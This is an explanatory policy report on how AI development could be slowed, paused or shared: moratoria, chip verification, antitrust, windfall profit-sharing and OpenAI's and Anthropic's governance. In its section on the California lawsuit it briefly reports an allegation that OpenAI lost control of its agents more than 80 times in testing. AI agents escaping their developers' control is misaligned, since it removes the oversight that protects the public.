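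Customers could also gain from slower research. In Gan's model, developers start with 45% of their compute serving customers. Under the best rule with a one-year delay, compute freed from research would raise that share to 87%. Customers might then get cheaper or more reliable service from existing models while they waited longer for better ones. Gan cautions that his model contains no prices or demand, so it cannot show whether customers would be better off overall.

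People could die because AI is delayed, and Amodei takes this seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths. If an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, the delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Under Gan's illustrative figures, a year's delay reduces that chance by 28 points, which easily justifies it. But someone who thinks the total risk is half a percent should oppose the delay. Most of the disagreement about pacing is therefore about how large the danger is and how much safety research can achieve in a year.

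Foreign rivals limit how long one country can slow AI development alone. If American developers were six months ahead and moved at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the lead would last a year. Export controls on chips might extend it, though Chinese companies already train some models on their own chips. To slow down for longer, the United States would have to reach an agreement with China or accept losing the lead.

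### When would states choose a moratorium?

A moratorium would stop development at a certain point instead of slowing it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in." The second condition gives ordinary people some say, which few safety rules do, though someone would still have to decide how much support is enough.

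Critics usually reply that no state would stop while its rival continued. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines that reply with a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. Two of the paper's seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, so they have an interest in the result. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A safe victory is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be much larger than 1, because losing control of superintelligence could be worse for a state than losing to its rival.

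In a simplified version, the states are equally capable, losing is worth 0, and a state that races alone is certain to reach superintelligence first. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Both states pause | It races while the other pauses | Both states race | It pauses while the other races |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.125 | −0.30 |
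| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.025 | −0.45 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 2, the critics are right that a state gains by breaking the moratorium. If the loss is 3, a state does better to keep the agreement as long as its rival does. In both cases, a state that expects its rival to race should race too, because its own pause would not prevent the catastrophe. Fear of disaster can therefore sustain a moratorium even when it is not enough to start one.

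Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. They call it Preemption when both states race, and Safe Harmony when the danger is so great that both pause whatever each expects the other to do. In a fourth situation, Subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind sees a chance to overtake it. Preemption is most likely when the two are close, so the risk of it grows if the gap between American and Chinese models continues to narrow. A smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing more attractive.

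The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. It cites open letters from researchers and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These are weak evidence of what state leaders think, and leaders would make the decision. The model also suggests that rapid progress in AI could work against a moratorium. States are readier to pause when they doubt whether superintelligence is possible, since neither can be sure of winning a sprint. Progress increases the fear of catastrophe, but it also removes that doubt.

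Verification may be the hardest part. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." A moratorium that China secretly broke would do the same. Belfield argues that inspectors could monitor AI chips. Frontier training needs large data centers, and many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for sensitive goods under nuclear export rules. Inspectors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center that was supposed to be idle. A late response might mean that the chip was being used for a secret training run, and the test would not reveal what the chip was computing. These checks would not find a data center that a state had kept off the register, and algorithms that need less compute would make such a site easier to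 hide.

A moratorium would postpone the fortunes and the job losses that more advanced AI could bring. It would not affect the wealth that companies had already earned or could still earn from existing models. Followers might catch up with the leaders during the moratorium, which would lower prices. People with untreated diseases would suffer much of the harm caused by the delay.

### One project instead of many competitors

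States could also end part of the race by training frontier models together. Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if that succeeded, and eventually absorb the members' remaining frontier projects. The partners would train models in highly secure shared facilities, so developers inside the partnership would no longer have to race each other.

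Two other institutions would support it. An International AI Agency, modeled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor national rules and promote access to AI and the sharing of its benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow only states with certified rules to import the most advanced chips. Participants would have a material reason to accept limits, and other countries could gain access to AI in return for restraint. The threat of losing chips is weaker against China, which makes its own.

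Merging even some of the developers could slow the race. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with three racing developers and 53% with two, because each of the two takes into account more of the danger it creates and has fewer rivals to beat. This calculation assumes that an industry moving at a given speed is equally dangerous however many developers it has. It also leaves out the danger of concentrated power.

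The plan also depends on political support that has weakened since Belfield wrote in September 2024. He counted the United States among the countries that already regulated frontier AI, largely because of an executive order that President Trump revoked four months later. Belfield expected the full set of institutions to take years or decades to build, which may be too slow if powerful AI arrives within a year or two. An allied project could also provoke a competing one in China. His plan leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage, when they might be hardest to reach.

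A joint project would change the distribution of wealth more directly than the other rules, because it would change who owns frontier AI. Its founding agreement could give member governments a share of the profits, or leave the profits with the companies while taxpayers paid for the data centers. It could also promise cheap access to countries that contributed nothing. Governments would have to settle these terms before the project succeeded, while members still needed each other's money and chips.

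## Would more competition spread the benefits better?

Some critics think the main danger is too little competition in AI. In their view, rules on development would make this worse, because the leading companies can tolerate rules that keep newcomers out. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded with a similar argument three days after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. He said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

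People with very different politics share this suspicion. Economists speak of regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that AI companies don't need to capture the rules because big business fathered them. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, complains in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies want immunity from collusion laws, a regulator of their own and an end to state rules. The critics disagree about the remedy. Teachout wants ordinary law to keep applying to AI companies, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, objects to new licensing. He accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI," after the offices that issue American driver's licenses, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV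 for AI.’*

### How safety rules could protect the leaders

Many costs of regulation do not depend on a company's size. If audits, security staff and lawyers cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of its revenue, while a startup with $100 million pays 50%. Waiting for approval also hurts newcomers more. A startup that spends $30 million a month and has nothing to sell would lose $90 million during a three-month review, while an established company could keep selling its previous model.

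What a standard requires can affect competition more than the cost of complying with it. Regulators need technical advice, and the leading developers, who have the most experience, may recommend tests that suit their own products without meaning any harm to rivals. A rule that requires developers to watch for misuse and cut off offenders could remove the leaders' cheapest competitors, open-weight models. A company that sells access to its model can comply, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because other people run the copies.

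Supporters of regulation reply that thresholds exempt small developers. This is largely true in California. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the state's threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. The law's heaviest duties also depend on revenue. The EU has no revenue test, and its threshold is a tenth as high, so reaching it would cost about $14 million. A well-funded startup could cross it, and would then lose the exemptions the AI Act gives open-weight developers.

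A company big enough to threaten the leaders will usually be big enough to fall under the rules, so exemptions help small companies more than they help competition at the frontier. But a challenger that spends $5 billion a year on compute could easily afford another $50 million for compliance, so compute is by far the higher barrier. The argument that rules entrench the leaders is therefore weak when it is about the cost of paperwork, but much more serious when it is about slow licensing or standards that open-weight developers cannot meet.

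There is little direct evidence so far. The OECD counted 22 active language models in January 2024 and 453 in April 2026, so the early rules did not stop companies from entering the market. But Europe's regulator received its main enforcement powers only in August 2026. Kahn points out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation, but an industry can thrive without much competition. In aviation, which Amodei uses as a comparison, Boeing and Airbus build most large passenger jets. Certification is only part of the reason, since designing a new jet costs billions of dollars anyway.

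### What can competition authorities do?

Officials disagree about whether they need to act yet. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now," according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He counted at least five frontier developers that kept overtaking each other. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025) also considers heavy enforcement premature. Baer and Wheeler's *Too little, too late* argues that enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets. Both sides could be right, because a market can be competitive now and still become concentrated before a court case ends. The OECD warns that acting early may hamper innovation, but waiting may leave a few companies too entrenched for remedies to work.

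Merger review lets authorities act early, but many AI deals are partnerships. A cloud company can invest in a developer that agrees to rent its computers, and gain influence without buying the developer. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control, so the merger rules did not apply. FTC staff had warned two months earlier that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. Authorities could cover these partnerships by reviewing large investments and exclusive computing contracts as well as takeovers.

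Access rules would require the owner of a scarce input to sell it to rivals on fair terms. Suppose a cloud company charges its own AI team $2 for an hour of chip time and a rival developer $4. If the rival has another $2 in costs for each hour of chip time, the higher price raises its total costs by half. A rule could require equal prices, but the cloud company might still serve its rival last when chips are scarce. In July 2025, an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that competition in cloud computing was not working well and recommended that the agency consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. US antitrust authorities were investigating the chip designer Nvidia in 2025, according to MLex.

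Interoperability means products from different companies work together, which makes it easier for customers to change providers. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. AI companies also need ways to reach customers. In September 2025, an American judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was unlawfully keeping rival chatbots off WhatsApp.

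A stronger remedy would forbid a company from owning both the infrastructure and the models that run on it. A cloud provider with no model of its own would have no reason to favor one model over another. None of these cases went that far. Separation could be expensive, because Google designs chips for its own models and developers such as OpenAI have relied on cloud companies for investment. It also wouldn't create new chip suppliers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that models that appear to compete may all depend on the same cloud or chip company.

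Competition can also leave some people with a smaller share. A newspaper that asks an AI developer to pay for its articles has little bargaining power if the developer can use many other newspapers instead. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain as groups. They want governments to clarify that this would not violate antitrust law, which can treat sellers who agree on terms as a cartel. Collective bargaining would send some of AI's revenue to people outside the industry. It could also raise costs for new developers, who can least afford to pay for data.

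### Who gains from cheap AI and open models?

The OECD's price index fell by nearly 80%, roughly halving each year. Price cuts reach people quickly and need no tax or government agency, but they help customers in proportion to what they buy. If prices fall by 80%, a company that spent $1 million a year on AI saves $800,000 on the same use, and a freelancer who spent $200 saves $160. Someone who doesn't use AI gains only if businesses that do pass on their savings.

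Open-weight models push prices down further because any company with enough chips can offer the same model. They also give users some independence, since the developer cannot withdraw a downloaded copy or raise the price of using it. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. That delay hardly matters to a student who wants help with algebra, but it matters much more to a bank defending itself against attackers who have a newer model.

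Even when a model's weights are free, running it takes expensive machines. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, takes up 500 gigabytes. It would fit on eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost about $140,000 a year to rent at $2 an hour per chip. Most users would therefore go to a hosting company that spreads the cost over many customers. They could choose between hosts but would still depend on someone else's compute.

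Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models would spread power widely, because using them profitably may require capital and the best closed models may stay ahead. A small firm can use an open model to compete with a large firm, but the large firm can use the same model with more data and customers. Free or cheap models also don't give users shares in an AI company or a regular income. Marciniak's review of evidence on data centers and work describes a similar division, in which benefits can spread widely while decisions and financial returns stay with a few companies.

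Open release can strengthen a company's position. The OECD warns that open software and common standards may draw customers into a bundle of products that favors whoever moved first. Publishing weights also carries a risk that price cuts do not. If a model turns out to help people build biological weapons, its developer can stop selling access but cannot recall downloaded copies. The case for publishing weights therefore weakens as models become more dangerous, even though wide access to more powerful models would also be more valuable.

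### More competitors can mean a faster race

In Gan's model of racing developers, each developer puts 11% of its compute into capability research when there are two developers, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four or five. A competition authority that split one leading company into two might therefore lower prices but also speed up the race. The exact shares depend on the model's assumptions.

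Gan finds that many developers could avoid a race if they all published their research findings immediately. None could get ahead, so moving faster wouldn't help anyone win. Each developer's discoveries would also advance everyone else's AI systems, so each would have to account for all the danger its research added. In Gan's model, developers would then slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together.

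Today's open-weight releases are far from this ideal. Companies publish finished models after a delay and keep much of their research private. Gan adds that foreign rivals could also use published findings. A developer that published everything while its competitors kept their secrets would help them overtake it, so voluntary openness has the same problem as a voluntary pause.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

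Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason," which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they ordinarily condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause could count as a limit on output because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

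Safety might not be a valid defense. An American engineering society once banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on antitrust law's basic assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the dangers are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But he doubts that company lawyers would want to litigate the question for years.

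The risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines four designs by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities triggers a pause:

| Design | Who commits developers to pause? | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nobody | Low | Rivals may continue |
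| Pausing agreement | The developers, by contract with each other | High | Looks like a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer, by contract with the auditor | Uncertain | One company's failed test still stops the others |
| Legal requirement | The government | None from obeying the law | Needs new legislation |

The features that make a pause work also make it legally risky. A company is more willing to pause if its rivals have made firm commitments, allow inspections and face penalties for cheating. All of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

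On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow development. The plaintiffs argue that a joint slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they do not object if each company slows down independently.

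The complaint is based on public statements. As Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei wrote that certain safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. A day after that, OpenAI's policy chief said that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs call this an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." But executives can agree that slowing down would be wise without promising each other to do it, and the complaint contains no internal documents recording such a promise.

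The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. If 20 million subscribers paid $240 a year each and a jury found that the slowdown had reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5%, damages would be $240 million, tripled to $720 million. Companies worth more than a trillion dollars could pay that. A court order against coordination would matter more than the damages to anyone who thinks a joint slowdown is necessary.

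### Exemptions, guidance and supervision

An agreement to slow down could serve both safety and profits. If three companies each spend $20 billion a year on research and agree to halve it, each saves $10 billion, and none has to fear that the other two will take its customers. The critics consider new rules combined with an exemption so dangerous because the rules could keep out newcomers while the exemption let the leaders stop competing. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, though it also proposes a structure for safety talks. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow one.

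Felstead proposes adapting two existing legal protections. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, with outside review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks. That would protect companies that warn each other about a dangerous model, but not companies that agree to stop building one.

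Government agencies could act without Congress. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened a public inquiry on new ones. The old guidelines had a safe zone for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another for joint research that had at least three independent rivals. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would probably have qualified for neither, so new guidelines would need a different test to cover one. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a plan. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and the department can later change its position.

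Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance or review letters. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Joint testing and warnings about dangerous behavior are much easier to defend than an agreement on how fast to develop models, so companies don't need a broad exemption to start cooperating.

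Felstead considers a law the cleanest way to impose a binding slowdown, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Congress could set the conditions for a pause, forbid companies to discuss prices or customers, and make the rule expire unless lawmakers renewed it. It could also hear from open-weight developers and customers, who would be excluded from a private meeting of the leading companies. Those companies could still lobby for terms that favored them, but they would have to persuade lawmakers instead of settling them among themselves.

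## Can companies bind themselves to share very large profits?

A company can promise to share its profits before it has any. The most detailed plan for this is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company that signed one would be bound to share its profits if they reached a scale no company has yet reached. No frontier developer is known to have signed one, but OpenAI and Anthropic have made their own promises, and OpenAI has already replaced its first.

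### Why promise early?

Promising to share very large profits costs a company little if it will probably never earn them. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year under their version of the clause. If investors discount future money by 10% a year, those payments are worth $65 billion in 2019, and a 1% chance of owing them costs about $650 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

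The company would start to benefit as soon as it signed. It could gain goodwill from customers, find it easier to hire people, and face less risk that a government would tax it heavily or nationalize it. Supporters also hope that sharing the profits would make developers less desperate to win.

Sharing profits can be awkward if a company waits until it has made them. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, it offered the colonial government a check for welfare spending in the colony, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want people to notice how much the company had made.

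O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as enormous profits became more likely. Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion suggests that such profits are now much more likely. At the same discount rate, a 5% chance of earning $5 trillion a year, starting in five years, would alone be worth about $1.5 trillion. A company in that position would give up about $144 billion of its present value by signing, more than 200 times the $650 million estimated in 2020. A board would struggle to defend that much as the price of a good reputation, though it could defend $650 million.

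### How the payments would rise

The clause measures profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A fixed sum would go out of date, especially if AI made the economy grow very fast. A profit of $1 trillion would be enormous today, but in an economy 50 times as large, it would be a smaller share of world output than Apple's profit was in 2018.

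The payments work like income tax, with a higher rate for each additional slice of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. The dollar figures assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly the current level.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share of this slice the company gives away |
|---|---|---:|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
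| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company earns $2.4 trillion before tax, or 2% of world output. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $240 billion on the last $1.2 trillion. The total is $250.8 billion, about 10.5% of its profit. Divided equally among eight billion people, that would be $31 each.

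The higher rate at each threshold applies only to profit above that threshold, so the company always keeps more money if it earns more. The small payments in the second bracket are useful practice for making larger ones. They would also make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding, since it would already have been paying.

The thresholds are so high, though, that a lot of concentrated wealth could fall outside the clause. Anthropic would owe nothing even if its profit rose to $75 billion a year. The amount owed also depends on how many companies share the profits. One company with a profit of $4.4 trillion would owe $651 billion, while four companies earning $1.1 trillion each would owe only $39 billion between them, even though their shareholders would together be just as rich. A lower threshold would bring in more money, but it would also make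 signing more expensive for the companies most likely to succeed.

### Would American courts allow it?

Directors of an American corporation must act in its best interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there follow the business judgment rule, which gives directors wide freedom to decide what is good for the company. A gift can benefit the company by earning goodwill, even if nobody can measure the benefit.

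The gift must also be reasonable in size. For guidance, Delaware courts look to federal tax law, which lets a corporation deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, a dispute over a company's gift to a museum, one estimate put the gift at 7% of the company's net income and another at 15% to 17%. The court approved the settlement that included the gift without choosing between the estimates. O'Keefe counted seven cases in which shareholders challenged corporate giving, and the courts upheld the gift in every one.

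A company whose profits equalled 10% of world output would give away 18% of them, more than either estimate in the museum case. The reply is that courts should judge a promise by its expected cost when the company made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at about $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but the options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them, because nobody knew they would be worth so much.

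This defense is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2020, because a court would now see a much larger expected cost at signing. But OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors can weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Those directors should therefore be freer to sign than directors of an ordinary corporation.

Enforcing a company's promise years later would require a different legal argument. American courts often enforce promises to charities even if the charity gives nothing in return. Shareholders could ask a judge to block the payments, but Delaware courts almost never cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore expect the clause to survive, though they admit that a court might depart from precedent because the contract is so unusual.

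### How could a company avoid paying?

The simplest way for a company to avoid sharing its profits would be to move them to an affiliate that had not signed. The contract could prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earned them. Selling the AI business to an outsider would not help the company much, because the sale price would count as profit. The company also could not legally pay everything out as dividends first, because it must set aside money for its debts before paying shareholders.

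Wealth that never appears as profit is harder to deal with. A company could spend all its revenue on new data centers and report no profit for years, while its rising share price made its owners rich. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using the company's market value as the trigger instead. The company might then owe money in a year when it had no profit, but it could pay in shares.

O'Keefe thinks it more likely that companies would start to serve their insiders, who might take benefits for themselves while shareholders lost the power to stop them. Those benefits might not be money. If a company's most valuable asset was access to its best AI, executives could use that access without selling it.

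Investors might also prefer a competitor that had promised nothing, which would put the more generous company at a disadvantage. To avoid this, a company could pay its donations in shares and sell new investors a class of shares with first claim on the windfall. But every such sale would leave less for the people the clause was meant to help.

A company that owed money under the clause would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. It might bribe or threaten officials, or outmatch its opponents in court with better lawyers and AI. O'Keefe and colleagues would choose courts in a country where the rule of law is strong and make the company pay the recipients' legal fees. The recipients could also get access to any AI that gave the company an advantage in the lawsuit. These measures would help against a company that still obeyed the courts. O'Keefe said he did not expect the project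 to solve the wider problem of companies becoming too powerful for the law to control.

Even a company that wanted to pay would have no suitable recipient, because no institution exists to spend the money on behalf of humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch several possible funds but don't settle how one would divide its money. Equal shares for every country would give each Icelander thousands of times as much as each Indian. Equal shares for every person would avoid that, but handing out cash may do less good than preventing malaria. If experts chose malaria prevention, people who wanted the cash could reasonably question the experts' authority to decide. One proposal is to let people elect some of the fund's managers, but a worldwide election would be a huge undertaking.

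### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap?

OpenAI tried a different kind of binding promise in 2019, when it created a for-profit company under its nonprofit to raise money. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Profits above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the business.

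The cap was stricter than the Windfall Clause in one respect, since investors would give up everything above it instead of at most half. It also did not depend on the size of the world economy. But if investors put in $10 billion with a cap of 100 times their investment, they could receive $1 trillion before the cap had any effect.

The arrangement lasted six years. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on what investors could earn. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. The foundation also received rights to additional shares.

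In a simplified version of the exchange, suppose the old investors could collect $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything:

| Total the business eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if it becomes the most profitable company in history, which is the case OpenAI designed the cap for. OpenAI therefore gave up the strongest part of its promise before anyone knew whether the promise would be needed.

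Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reported that the new structure would make it easier for OpenAI to profit from its technology. That fits the warning in the Windfall Clause proposal that investors would favor companies without limits on profits. A profit cap is hard to keep when a company needs new money every year and its investors want the cap removed.

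### What did courts and attorneys general do?

State attorneys general oversee charities in the United States and can take them to court for misusing their assets. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so both states reviewed its plan. According to Delaware News (2025), the company first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after pressure from Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California.

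Jennings announced in October 2025 that she would not object to the revised plan. The day before, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) under which the nonprofit kept control of the new company. The conditions require the company to put public safety ahead of shareholders' interests, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* adds that OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting the foundation's powers, and that they can go to court over a dispute.

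Sources disagree about whether the foundation really controls the company. JD Supra says the foundation has the exclusive power to appoint and remove the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, says its power to remove them is not exclusive. Only two members of the foundation's board must be from outside the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to meet that requirement. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory," because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

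Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it for departing from its nonprofit origins. A jury decided in OpenAI's favor in 2026, Gizmodo reported. Musk was a wealthy early donor with excellent lawyers, so someone who only hoped to benefit from OpenAI's mission would have had even less chance of holding the company to it.

In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and answered subpoenas with little more than public information. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The case concerns unfair business practices and public nuisance, not the distribution of profits, but it shows that Bonta is willing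 to take OpenAI to court a year after letting the restructuring go ahead.

### What has the foundation given away?

The foundation's assets grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to $167 billion at the end, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. About $140 billion of the $167 billion was equity in the company, and the rest was rights to more shares.

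In the same year, the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. Over eight months of 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The foundation has said it will give $25 billion for health and for protection against the dangers of AI. At $1 billion every eight months, it would need almost 17 years to commit that much. American private foundations must generally spend about 5% of their assets each year. That rule would require the OpenAI Foundation to spend more than $8 billion a year, but it does not count as a private foundation. It has a fair excuse for starting slowly, because shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell and a new charity needs time to hire people who can judge grants.

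The foundation's wealth creates a conflict of interest. If the safety committee stopped a dangerous model and the company lost a tenth of its value, the foundation would lose about $17 billion, roughly 400 times what it gave away in 2025. Its board members might still do the right thing, but doing so would cost the foundation billions of dollars meant for charity.

A public share offering would make it easier for the foundation to sell some of its stake. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for an offering in June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). In September, Altman ruled out going public that year, saying the company wanted to put safety first, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

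Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at the new valuation. But each time the company sells new shares, the foundation's percentage falls unless the foundation also receives more shares.

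### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledge

Anthropic has no profit cap. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust affects who controls the company but does not give the public any money. The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of its directors, a number that grows over time to a majority. These directors might decide to give profits away, but the trust does not require it.

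As Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce its terms. A big enough majority of shareholders can also change the terms without the trustees' consent. The trust can therefore resist a few impatient investors, but not if nearly all of them oppose it. Since the company's stock market listing, its shareholders have included many new investors.

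Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had promised to match those donations. Unlike the Windfall Clause, the founders' pledge does not depend on record profits. If the seven founders each owned 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, they would give away $84 billion of their combined $105 billion, but that would be only 5.6% of the company's value. Outside investors, who own much of the rest, have made no such pledge.

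A public pledge usually depends on the giver's reputation. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half their wealth, is explicitly nonbinding. Technology entrepreneurs who join the charity Founders Pledge, however, make a binding promise to donate part of the money they get from selling their shares. Nobody could make Anthropic's founders donate unless they have signed a similar contract.

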